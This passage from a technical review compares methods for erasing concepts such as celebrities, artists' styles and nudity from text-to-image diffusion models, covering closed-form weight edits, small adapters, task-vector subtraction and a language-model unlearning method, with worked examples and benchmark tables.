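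*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared RECE with UCE on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to bring back erased nudity. The attack success rate was 39% after UCE and 18% after RECE. After RECE erased 100 celebrities, however, a detector recognised only 21.78% of the celebrities that RECE was supposed to keep.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) also repeats UCE's calculation, but does so to obtain a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

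### Editing only the directions that retained concepts do not use

UCE balances errors on retained concepts against errors on targets, and the errors add up as the list of targets grows. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the error on retained concepts to be zero. Let C₀ be the matrix whose columns are the retained concepts' vectors. SPEED allows only weight changes Δ for which Δ C₀ = 0, so every retained vector gives the same output as before.

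To find these changes, SPEED applies singular value decomposition to C₀C₀ᵀ, splitting the matrix into perpendicular directions and their strengths. The directions with zero strength, which no retained concept uses, form the null space. SPEED builds a matrix P that projects vectors onto this space, then finds the Δ that best moves the targets to their anchors when the weights become W_old + ΔP.

In the worked example, p has a component in every direction except the one perpendicular to it, (0.8, −0.6). SPEED could edit along that direction and move the target without affecting p. If the anchor were also on the retained list, p and the anchor would span the plane, and SPEED could not edit anything.

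The same thing happens with long lists in a real model. As the number of retained concepts grows, the null space shrinks, and the program has to start using directions that retained concepts do use, if only weakly. SPEED addresses this in three ways:

- It first computes an edit that ignores the retained concepts, measures how far this would shift each of them, and keeps only those that shift by more than the average.
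- It adds variants of these concepts by shifting their vectors in directions to which W_old barely responds, so the variants keep roughly the same meaning.
- It requires exactly unchanged outputs for the marker that opens every prompt and for the empty prompt, since both play a part in every picture.

When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the plain null-space edit gave an average FID of 50.43 on four other artists, measured against the original model's images. Fixing the two constant inputs lowered this to 48.17, filtering the list lowered it to 38.02, and adding the variants lowered it to 29.35. So a shorter, better-chosen list of retained concepts protected the other artists more than a long one did.

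SPEED's results also worsen less than UCE's as the number of targets grows. When the targets increased from Snoopy alone to Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, the FID for Pikachu rose from 16.81 to 21.40 with SPEED and from 19.06 to 29.20 with UCE.

The zero-error guarantee covers only the exact vectors on the retained list. As *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out, the vector for "church" varies slightly with the rest of the prompt, so retained concepts can still shift a little.

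Strict protection can also keep an edit from fully erasing the target. When Sun and colleagues used SPEED to remove airplanes, a classifier still detected airplanes in 57.8% of the images. The figure was 38.5% for birds but only 0.4% for cats.

### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Sun and colleagues attribute these trade-offs to the form of the edit. UCE and SPEED add a correction to the weight matrix, which changes both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. Their own method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or mirrors all the columns together:

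W = Q W_old, with QᵀQ = I

Multiplying W_old by the orthogonal matrix Q changes the directions of its columns but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. This is equivalent to adding (Q − I)W_old, so OCE only restricts which corrections the edit can make.

The argument for this restriction rests on a small test with pictures of a cat. Halving all the weights hardly changed the cat. Applying the same small rotation to every column turned it into something else, while rotating each column separately ruined the picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that direction encodes a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns preserve general image quality. A test on one animal is weak evidence for such a broad claim, so the case for OCE depends mostly on its results.

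Its simplest version adds the orthogonality condition to UCE's objective. Suppose the columns of a matrix A are the old outputs for the targets and retained concepts, and the columns of B are the desired outputs. Finding the best Q is then the orthogonal Procrustes problem, whose solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal.

An orthogonal edit preserves the distance between two concepts, so it can't move the target exactly onto the anchor and leave the anchor in place. In the worked example, with p as the only retained concept, the best orthogonal matrix sends the target to (−0.14, 0.99), close to the anchor's old output. But it also sends the anchor to (0.99, 0.14), close to the target's old output, and p to (0.71, 0.71). A real model has many more dimensions in which to avoid such a swap, but an orthogonal edit still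 can't merge the two concepts.

The full method therefore drops the one-to-one matching. It pushes the space spanned by all the targets' outputs away from directions perpendicular to the anchors' outputs. It still protects each retained concept individually, and also protects the average behaviour of the words in 30,000 COCO captions, which it computes once in advance. OCE applies this only to the key matrices.

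When Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with the full method, 3.44% of the targets remained recognisable. The figure rose to 7.59% with one-to-one matching and to 6.72% without the protection for caption words. The team acknowledges that a picture may show something between the target and the anchor, so OCE is less suitable when the replacement has to be exact.

Across ten object classes, each erased separately, OCE left the target recognisable in 2.7% of images on average. The figure was 8.5% for MACE (which trains small adapters), 12.8% for SPEED and 13.5% for UCE. With OCE, accuracy on the other classes was 98.6%, the same as for the unedited model.

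The next table compares two sets of results for erasing 100 celebrities while keeping 100 others. "Erased" and "retained" give the share of images in which a face detector recognised the right person.

| Method | Erased, Li and colleagues | Retained, Li and colleagues | Erased, Sun and colleagues | Retained, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.18% | 89.66% | 99.17% | 97.51% |
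| UCE | 0.00% | 20.92% | 58.67% | 76.79% |
| RECE | 2.43% | 23.71% | 0.00% | 21.78% |
| MACE | 4.80% | 80.20% | 8.02% | 91.60% |
| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 5.21% | 92.67% |
| OCE | n/a | n/a | 3.44% | 94.42% |

The two teams agree that SPEED preserves more of the other celebrities than MACE does. SPEED takes 5 seconds, compared with about half an hour for MACE. OCE takes 4.3 seconds and improves on SPEED by about two percentage points on each measure. SPEED's time excludes preparing its retained list, so OCE's practical speed advantage is larger than the difference between their reported times.

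UCE destroyed the model in one test and left most of the targets recognisable in the other, so the two results can't both be measures of the method itself. The teams probably weighted erasure and preservation differently, with the first favouring erasure and the second preservation. UCE also performed well in its own paper, where it erased 100 artists and preserved 900 others. A poor score for UCE as a baseline may therefore reflect the settings more than the formula.

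Adding RECE's repeated search to OCE cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion, another set of adversarial prompts for nudity, from 12% to 1%, while FID rose only from 38.31 to 39.73. OCE is less reliable on FLUX.1-dev, where Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 93% on the unedited model.

### Describing the target by what the layer produces

All these methods identify the target by the text vectors of its name, but a prompt for a yellow cartoon mouse with a lightning-shaped tail may produce Pikachu without using the name. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026, listed at ICML 2026) instead uses the outputs, or activations, of each cross-attention layer. These depend on both the text and the partly generated image, so they reflect how the model is using the prompt at that point in generation.

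The first test was whether a classifier recognises paraphrases better from activations than from text vectors. For each target, two simple classifiers were trained on the same short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu", one using text vectors and the other using activations. On longer, more varied prompts for the same target, the classifier that used activations recognised about five times as many as the one that used text vectors.

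Their method, PURE, turns this description into an edit in three steps:

1. Run the model for ten steps on each prompt for the target, from ten random starting points. At each layer, record the activation averaged over the picture. Do the same with prompts for retained concepts.
2. For each layer, find the main directions in the target's activations, enough to account for 95% of their variation, and build a matrix P_F that projects onto them. Build P_R in the same way from the retained concepts.
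3. Replace both the key and the value matrix W with E W, where E = I − P_F(I − P_R).

When E is applied to a vector x, the factor (I − P_R) removes whatever x shares with the retained concepts, P_F picks out the part of the remainder that belongs to the target, and E subtracts that part from x. Vectors in the retained concepts' directions therefore pass through unchanged. With the vectors from the worked example, E = [[0.36, 0.48], [0, 1]], which leaves p unchanged and shrinks the target from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0). Some of the target survives because it overlaps with p. PURE has no anchor, so the edit weakens the target without specifying a replacement.

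Moon and colleagues erased ten concepts, one at a time, and tested each edit on 10,000 prompts that describe the target in many different ways. Their baselines included UCE and CURE, a 2025 method that makes a similar projection using text vectors. Each table cell gives the share of images that still showed the target, then the share that correctly showed retained concepts of the same kind.

| Targets | Unedited | UCE | CURE | PURE |
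|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three artists' styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 42.7% / 58.7% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Three cartoon characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Three celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 48.2% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.7% |

PURE removes far more than CURE and also preserves slightly more, which supports using activations. UCE removes characters and celebrities more completely than PURE, even when the prompts vary, but does more damage to neighbouring concepts. A developer who must stop a model from drawing one real person might still prefer UCE.

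A revised version of the paper, which renames the method CASE, uses more varied prompts for Pikachu in both kinds of edit. This helped the text-based edit remove him but also damaged other characters more. When the retained list was lengthened to protect those characters, Pikachu reappeared. The activation-based edit had a milder form of the same trade-off.

Nudity remains difficult for closed-form edits to remove. In the first version, it appeared in 51.5% of the unedited model's images, 51.4% after UCE and 35.2% after PURE, but only 22.2% after ESD. In the revised version, which uses a different nudity detector, a search for adversarial prompts succeeded in 34.7% of cases against the activation-based edit, compared with 95.8% for ESD and 99.2% for UCE.

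## Small adapters trained to suppress a concept

A closed-form edit takes seconds, but it changes the model's weights directly. A developer who later wants to restore one artist and remove another has to go back to the original matrices and compute a new edit for the whole list. Adapters store each removal separately, so the developer can switch one off, load several together or try one on a related model.

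Lyu, Yang and colleagues argue for this flexibility in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024). Laws and social norms change, and people have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion into many specialised versions. Earlier methods require another round of training for every change to the list of targets and every new version of the model.

### An adapter made of two vectors

Their adapter, SPM (short for "concept-SemiPermeable Membrane"), is a LoRA of rank one, the smallest possible. A layer that used to compute Wx now computes

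y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

The dot product of v_reg with the layer's input x sets how strongly the adapter pushes the output, and v_sig sets the direction. Training adjusts only these two vectors.

In the earlier example, W is the identity matrix, the target is (1, 0), the anchor is (0, 1) and the preserved concept p is (0.6, 0.8). An adapter could use v_reg = (0.8, −0.6) and v_sig = (−1.25, 1.25). The target's dot product with v_reg is 0.8, so the adapter adds 0.8 v_sig = (−1, 1) and the output becomes (0, 1), the anchor's original output. The dot product for p is zero, so its output doesn't change. The anchor's output moves to (0.75, 0.25), as it did under UCE, because both edits produce the same matrix.

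Lyu and colleagues put an SPM on the linear and convolutional layers of the denoiser. This adds about 0.05% to the model's parameters. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, lists one SPM for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 1.7 MB. Raising the rank to 2, 4 or 8 did not consistently improve results when the team erased Mickey Mouse.

The erasing loss is close to ESD's. It minimises

‖e_new(target) − [e_old(anchor) − h(e_old(target) − e_old(anchor))]‖²

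where e_new is the prediction with the adapter and e_old the prediction without it. With an empty prompt as the anchor, which is the default, the expression in square brackets is ESD's training target. SPM therefore differs from ESD mainly in where it stores the change and how it protects other concepts.

The protection comes from a second loss, called latent anchoring. (The name is confusing, since it concerns retained concepts and not the anchor.) Ideally, the adapter would leave the predictions for all other concepts unchanged, but nobody can train on all of them, and synonyms of the target ought to change. The program therefore samples text vectors c with probability proportional to

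(1 − |cos(c, target)|)^α

and penalises any difference between the new and old predictions for them. At the default α = 1, a vector with a similarity of 0.2 to the target is eight times as likely to come up as one with a similarity of 0.9. Distant concepts get the most protection and synonyms get little. Unlike Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia, SPM needs no generated pictures for this step.

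The method also does little to protect concepts closely related to the target, whether or not they should change. Erasing Mickey Mouse changed pictures of SpongeBob much more than pictures of dogs (FID of 36.02 versus 7.40, measured against the original model's pictures), and Minnie Mouse began to lose her appearance.

### Scaling the adapter to the prompt

When several SPMs run together, each slightly disturbs pictures that have nothing to do with its target. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply each adapter's contribution by a gate γ between 0 and 1, which depends on the prompt:

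y = Wx + Σ γ_i (v_reg,i · x) v_sig,i

One measure of a prompt's relevance is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the whole prompt and for the target's name. The other words in a long prompt lower this similarity, even when the prompt names the target. For example, a prompt for a swirling night sky above a village, "in the style of Van Gogh", scores only 0.46 against "Van Gogh", so an adapter scaled by this score would run at less than half strength.

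To correct this, the gate also computes the share of the target's tokens that occur in the prompt, and uses whichever measure is higher. All the tokens of "Van Gogh" occur in the example prompt, so γ rises to 1. In the two-dimensional example, a prompt for the anchor alone has zero similarity to the target and shares no words with it, so the gate closes and the anchor keeps its original output of (0, 1).

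Counting words also causes errors. If each first name and surname is one token, a prompt for Bill Murray contains half the tokens in "Bill Clinton", so the adapter that suppresses Clinton runs at half strength or more. The count doesn't help when a prompt describes the target without naming it, because the strength then depends on similarity alone.

The gate and latent anchoring both protect other concepts. Erasing Mickey Mouse without either safeguard gave an FID of 103.50 for Snoopy. Using one safeguard reduced it to between 42 and 51, and using both reduced it to 31.28.

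### How much SPM removes and preserves

The following table gives the FID for Pikachu as more characters are erased. FID is measured against the original model's pictures, so lower is better.

| Characters erased | ESD | Concept Ablation | Selective Amnesia | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 72.18 | 71.22 | 42.95 | 18.61 |
| Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | 114.25 | 105.43 | 129.52 | 26.69 |
| Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob | 137.23 | 102.79 | 167.79 | 33.19 |

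SPM alters images of Pikachu far less than the other methods do, although the damage still grows with each added target. On ordinary COCO captions, FID against real photographs rose only from 13.24 to 13.26 with all three adapters. Lyu and colleagues also erased 20 Disney characters one after another. In their sample pictures, ESD's birds, cats and flowers gradually turned into empty backgrounds, while SPM's remained recognisable.

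The evidence for removal is weaker. After erasing Snoopy, Lyu and colleagues used CLIP to label each picture as either Snoopy or the replacement concept. CLIP chose the replacement for 77.62% of ESD's pictures but only 20.12% of SPM's. They consider SPM's removal sufficient because their sample pictures no longer show the character. This test is a poor one for pictures that show neither concept, but the samples don't measure how often Snoopy still appears.

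SPM did better on artists' styles. According to the supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, erasing Van Gogh with SPM reduced the CLIP score for his style from 74.01 to 51.80, close to ESD's 50.64. These scores are on a different scale from the CLIP scores given earlier. FID for Picasso was 35.39 with SPM and 94.88 with ESD. An SPM can also remove a single memorised picture. On a similarity score for detecting copies, the edited model's version of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* scored 0.04 against the original model's, while another Hokusai print, *Red Fuji*, scored 0.77.

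These harder targets needed different settings. The team recommends doubling γ for styles. For nudity, they doubled γ, tripled h and trained for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, this reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected by 85.3%.

### Moving an adapter to another model

Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and to three popular community models, RealisticVision, DreamShaper and ChillOutMix. In the sample images, the target concepts disappeared from these models' outputs as well. An adapter trained to suppress "cat" removed cats or replaced them with people, some of whom had cat ears.

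The nudity adapter transferred less well. In one DreamShaper example, it failed to clothe the figures until the team doubled its strength. There are no measured success rates for any of these transfers, so a developer would have to test each adapter on each model. All the tested models are also closely related to the one the team used to train the adapters. *GRACE* (2026), a later adapter method, trains separate adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, which have different architectures.

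SPM saves time mostly because an adapter trained on one model can be reused on others. Training one takes 1.2 hours on an A100 processor, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD, but ESD training must be repeated for every model. Lyu and colleagues calculate that removing 20 concepts from five models, and generating 60 test pictures with each model, would take 24.5 hours with SPM, 40.25 with Concept Ablation and 70.25 with ESD.

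### Training an adapter against other wordings

SPM trains on the target's name, so it may miss prompts that describe the target in other words. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, address this weakness with a slightly larger adapter, called an eraser, which has 0.37% as many parameters as the denoiser. It sits after each cross-attention layer and removes the target from that layer's output.

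Receler also uses ESD's loss, with two additions:

- A penalty discourages the eraser from changing parts of the picture where the target's words receive little attention. The program finds these parts by applying a threshold to the original model's attention maps.
- Training alternates between the eraser and an opponent. The opponent searches for extra prompt vectors that make the edited model draw the target again, and the eraser then learns to resist them.

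The team erased ten kinds of object, each from its own copy of the model, and checked for them with an object detector. With plain prompts such as "a photo of an airplane", the target appeared in 14.9% of Receler's pictures and 17.1% of ESD's. With paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as a description of a stealth bomber at dusk, the figures rose to 17.6% and 39.9%. Other objects appeared in 82.1% of Receler's pictures, compared with 87.9% of the unedited model's.

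Both additions contributed to this result. The eraser alone left the target in 34.9% of the pictures generated from paraphrased prompts. Adding only the penalty reduced this to 26.3%, and adding only the opponent reduced it to 20.9%.

Huang and colleagues erase several concepts at once by averaging the outputs of separately trained erasers. They demonstrate this only with sample pictures. The method is unlikely to work for long lists of concepts, because if only one of ten erasers responds to a prompt, averaging cuts its effect to a tenth.

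### Merging one hundred adapters

MACE, which Lu and colleagues used to remove 100 celebrities, also trains one adapter per concept but combines the adapters into a single set of weights. The method has three stages.

1. A closed-form edit changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention. It uses the same kind of formula as UCE, but applies it to the words around the target and leaves the target's own word alone. In a prompt about an airplane, for instance, the other words get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky". This removes the traces of the target that the text encoder has spread through the prompt.
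2. Each target gets its own LoRA adapter on the edited matrices. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks where it appears. Fifty training steps then reduce the attention that those areas pay to the target's words. Most of these steps use late stages of generation, when a face is already taking on a particular identity.
3. A second closed-form calculation merges the adapters.

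Simply adding the adapters together fails because each one also affects inputs meant for the others. MACE instead treats each adapter as a source of examples. Let W′ be a matrix after the first stage, B_iA_i the adapter for target i, c_ij the text vectors from prompts for that target, and p the vectors to preserve. The merged matrix W is the one that minimises

Σ‖W c_ij − (W′ + B_iA_i) c_ij‖² + λ Σ‖W p − W_old p‖²

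Each adapter therefore determines the output only for its own target, and any effect it would have had on other inputs is excluded from the calculation.

Tests on the 100 celebrities show how much each part contributes. After the first stage alone, the face recogniser still identified 67.79% of the targets. With adapters trained evenly across all time steps, replacing the weighted sum with the fitted merge nearly doubled recognition of the retained celebrities, to 61.78%, but the recogniser still identified 18.70% of the targets. Concentrating the training on late time steps raised recognition of the retained celebrities to 84.56% and lowered recognition of the targets to 4.31%.

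MACE also handles synonyms well. Across ten kinds of object, CLIP recognised the target in 10.53% of pictures generated from prompts that used a synonym, compared with 23.18% for UCE and 83.64% for the unedited model. However, the combined score for celebrities falls as the number of celebrities erased grows from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this could prevent the method from erasing thousands of concepts.

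### Erasing one person from a shared picture

SPM's gate opens or closes for the whole picture, so if a prompt asks for two people and only one is a target, the adapter may also alter the other. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) presents GLoCE, which gates each location in the picture separately.

Let x be the vector of features that a layer outputs at one location. GLoCE replaces it with

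f(x) = (1 − s)x + s(Px + b)

When the gate s is 0, the features are unchanged. When s is 1, the matrix P removes the main directions in which the target's features vary and keeps only what lies in the main directions of the anchor's features. The constant b then shifts the result so that the average of the target's features equals the anchor's average.

The gate measures how far x lies in a direction typical of the target:

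s = σ(a(‖Vᵀ(x − m)‖² − k))

Here m is the average for a general prompt such as "a celebrity", and V holds the main directions in which the target differs from that average. For celebrities, one direction was enough. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold k, and a large value of a makes the rise almost a step. The threshold k is the average of the highest scores that similar people on the retained list produce, plus a margin.

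GLoCE needs no training. It generates a few pictures of the target, the anchor and similar people, records the features, and calculates all the adapter's parameters from those features.

To test it, Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, then used 600 prompts that each asked for one of them together with someone else. They chose prompts for which a detector recognised both faces with near certainty in the unedited model's pictures. The table shows how often the detector recognised each person after the edit.

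| Method | Erased person (lower is better) | Other person (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.67% |
| MACE | 9.50% | 81.83% |
| GLoCE without its gate | 0.67% | 74.83% |
| GLoCE | 1.17% | 95.17% |

GLoCE preserves the other person better than MACE does, but only because of its gate. Without the gate, it does worse than MACE. Doubling the gate's margin raised recognition of the other person to 97.83%, but the erased person then appeared in 6.50% of the pictures.

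GLoCE's advantage over MACE is smaller on prompts for one person at a time. With GLoCE, the detector recognised 0.95% of the erased celebrities and 88.38% of 100 retained ones, compared with 3.29% and 84.64% with MACE.

GLoCE is designed for targets that occupy part of a picture, but it also works on nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found eight exposed body parts in GLoCE's images, compared with 743 for the unedited model and 111 for MACE. UnlearnDiff, an attack that searches for adversarial prompts, still succeeded 39.44% of the time.

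GRACE also computes its gate from the model's internal features. At each step and layer, it measures what proportion of the feature vector's length lies in a set of directions associated with the target. The adapter switches on when this proportion exceeds roughly the value expected for a random vector, plus a margin. Such a gate can respond to an unusual description of the target if the description produces similar features.

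### Merging compared with gating

A developer can merge an SPM by adding the matrix v_sig v_regᵀ to W, but this removes the gate, because γ depends on the prompt and a fixed matrix is the same for every prompt. GLoCE's gate can't be merged either, because it varies across the image.

Without a gate, a merged adapter affects every picture to some degree. According to Civitai's instructions for SPM, loading the adapters as ordinary LoRAs turns the gate off and increases the effect on other concepts. MACE limits this effect by fitting the merged matrix to a list of vectors to preserve. *Z-Erase* (2026), a method for newer image models, instead restricts each adapter's training to a particular part of the network, so the changes for different concepts overlap less and can be merged without retraining.

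*Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) raises a separate objection to fixed adapters. A broad concept can take many visual forms, each of which needs a different correction, and a single update may only average those corrections. The paper proposes adjusting the update to each prompt, and *UnHype* likewise generates adapters on demand.

Unlike merging, gating also slows image generation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an image takes 3 seconds to generate without adapters and that each SPM adds 0.15 seconds, so 20 SPMs double the time.

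The choice also depends on who controls the software. Anyone who downloads a model with separate adapters can delete them, or the code that calls them, and get the original model back. A merged model has no separate part to delete, although someone who also has the adapter can subtract it. Gating therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only prompts from users. A company that publishes the weights needs to merge the adapters, even though merging does more damage to other concepts.

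### Civitai's use of SPMs

Civitai merged its adapters even though it ran the generator itself. It announced in a press release on 10 April 2024 that it was testing SPMs on its platform to prevent child sexual abuse material. Some widely used models had been trained on both adult sexual content and pictures of children, and could combine the two. Civitai said its SPMs could remove the concept of children from these models.

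Civitai's undated instructions describe how it trained SPMs for several concepts and merged them into one, as people do with ordinary LoRAs, to moderate its own generator. By Civitai's account of how SPMs work, merging them meant losing the gate.

In January 2025, Civitai sought a replacement for its existing safeguards, offering $1,000 for a system in which a language model would rewrite unsafe prompts. In its announcement, *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (30 January 2025), Civitai said the existing safeguards sometimes reduced image quality or conflicted with users' LoRAs, and were hard to adapt to newer models such as Flux. It did not name SPMs, but one would expect these problems from merged adapters.

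Civitai has probably stopped relying on SPMs since then. Its article *From Regex to Real-Time* (30 November 2025) mentions them only as part of the system in place at the start of that year. The article's list of current safeguards includes prompt scanning, image classification, detection of real people and user review, but not SPMs. It does not say whether or when the company switched them off.

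## Subtracting adapters and generating them on demand

SPM, Receler and MACE all train an adapter to suppress a concept. A developer can also train the model to produce more of the unwanted output, record how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original weights. This kind of training is routine and needs only examples of the output. The method also has no anchor, so the developer doesn't have to decide what the model should produce instead.

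### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the recorded change a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. The edited model is

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

where λ sets the strength, which the developer chooses by testing several values. The edit needs no further training, and the new model is the same size and speed as the old one.

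In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the layer's matrix is the identity, the target is (1, 0), the anchor is (0, 1) and the preserved concept p is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning on the target alone strengthens its output to (1.5, 0), the change is τ = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. Subtracting it with strength λ = 2 leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which turns the target's output into zero and doesn't affect the anchor. But p shrinks to (0, 0.8), because it partly points in the target's direction. At λ = 1 the target's output is only halved, and at λ = 4 it is reversed to (−1, 0).

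Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. They made CLIP forget eight tasks, one at a time, including recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. They also subtracted a random vector that matched the task vector's size in every layer. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model, ViT-L/14.

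| Edit | Task to forget (lower is better) | ImageNet (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector reduced ImageNet accuracy by exactly as much as the task vector did. Any change of that size therefore seems to cause this side effect, while the forgetting depends on the direction of the change.

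The method also works on language models. After GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic comments, 57% of the text it produced was toxic. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share of its text that was toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%, whereas fine-tuning on polite comments only cut it to 1.8%. Subtraction slightly raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to 16.9.

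### When subtraction leaves other abilities alone

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, describe the property that makes this possible, which they call weight disentanglement. Take several tasks with no inputs in common, and let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for input x. The model is disentangled if, for any multiples α_t of the task vectors,

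f(x; θ + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ + α_i τ_i) when x belongs to task i, and f(x; θ) when x belongs to none of them

In other words, each vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task. The edit in the worked example meets this condition for the anchor but not for p.

Real networks meet this condition only approximately, and only close to their original weights. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added pairs of task vectors to a CLIP model, the vectors interfered little at small multiples but much more at multiples above 1. Strong subtraction is therefore risky even when the vector is good. The property comes from pre-training, since a randomly initialised network doesn't have it.

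Fine-tuning can strengthen disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original weights,

f(x; θ) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ)

and fine-tuned that instead. On ViT-L/14, subtracting the resulting vectors reduced accuracy on the tasks to forget to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was 72.5% in both cases.

Linearising is expensive, however. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, it can double memory use and make training two to three times slower. Their cheaper alternative, OrthoReg, starts from the idea that two tasks can't interfere if they rely on different columns of the weight matrices. In practice tasks share columns, so OrthoReg adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

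Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

ΔW is the change to one layer's matrix, I is the identity, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular and have length one. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty also pushes the vectors for different tasks towards being perpendicular, and their measurements on a CLIP model support this.

In the forgetting test, each edited model had to keep at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The penalty produced the largest gain on ViT-L/14 when only the attention layers were fine-tuned, an approach that *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) had proposed for better disentanglement. There, the penalty lowered accuracy on the tasks to forget from 24.85% to 14.67%. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.42% to 75.40%, compared with 77.44% for the unedited model.

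That result is the best case. The penalty gained only 1.76 points with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, and nothing with linearised fine-tuning, which already reached 8.36% without it. The attention-only edit without the penalty stayed well above the ImageNet floor of about 73.6%, so subtracting a larger multiple might have closed part of the gap. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) proposes another penalty for the same purpose, which needs no data from the other tasks.

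### Subtracting a concept from an image generator

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied subtraction to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. For each target, they fine-tuned the denoiser for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures with empty captions, 15 generated by the model and 15 from Google Images. The model therefore learned to draw the target whatever the prompt. As a result, the weight change they subtracted had no particular link to the target's name, whereas ESD trains on the name.

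They first compared the two approaches on a small generator of handwritten digits. After fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when asked for a zero, 1.4% of the pictures still contained zeros, compared with 0.4% after subtracting a task vector. Accuracy on the other digits was 97.3% with both methods. The methods were therefore nearly equal on ordinary requests, and the difference appeared only when the team searched for unusual inputs.

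Choosing the strength is the hard part, because a multiple that stops Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him may be too small to stop it for other inputs. Pham and colleagues therefore look for 100 artificial word vectors, spread over five ranges of similarity to the target's name, that each make the original model draw the target. They generate a picture from each vector with the edited model, and increase the strength until the highest CLIP similarity between any picture and the name is low enough. In a test on Van Gogh, using fewer than five vectors made an edit that was too weak look sufficient.

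Greater strength also does more damage to unrelated concepts. Leaving some blocks of the denoiser unedited reduces the damage, but the best blocks to leave unedited vary with the target. The team measured the damage on only six retained concepts, including Picasso, garbage trucks and Brad Pitt, which is few for an edit that can change the whole denoiser.

On ordinary prompts, subtraction removes less than ESD and UCE, but more than two methods that only steer the model during generation. Across ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 10.8% of pictures after subtraction, down from 77.9% before it. The figure was 0.2% for ESD and 2.9% for UCE. When the erased object was a French horn, it still appeared in 26.1% of pictures. But subtraction resisted optimised inputs far better than ESD or UCE did. Pham and colleagues don't know how to subtract a large number of concepts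 without badly damaging the model.

### Subtracting only part of an adapter

A weight change often contains things worth keeping. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Llama 3.2-3B a set of facts through a single LoRA adapter, then tried to make it forget half of them. Subtracting the whole adapter removed almost everything, including the facts they wanted to keep.

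MAAT divides the adapter into smaller pieces. A LoRA's product BA is a sum of r terms, each of them one column of B multiplied by the matching row of A. These terms are the adapter's rank dimensions, and some may matter more than others for the facts to be forgotten. The method has four steps, during which the base model's weights stay frozen:

1. Run gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten, first removing from each update any part that conflicts with the facts to be kept.
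2. Score every rank dimension by how strongly its column of B affects the error on the facts to be forgotten. In the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately after attention, set the highest-scoring dimensions to zero.
3. In each B, select the half of the columns with the highest scores and subtract a multiple of them.
4. Train on the retained facts to bring the model's outputs and internal features back towards their earlier values. Extra terms discourage confident answers about the forgotten facts and any return towards the subtracted columns.

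Yagnik and colleagues tested the model on 500 questions about facts to forget and 500 about facts to keep, and used a second language model to mark the answers.

| Method | Forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the whole adapter | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 53.2% |
| Further training on the retained facts only | 77.4% | 35.2% |
| MAAT | 77.4% | 71.6% |

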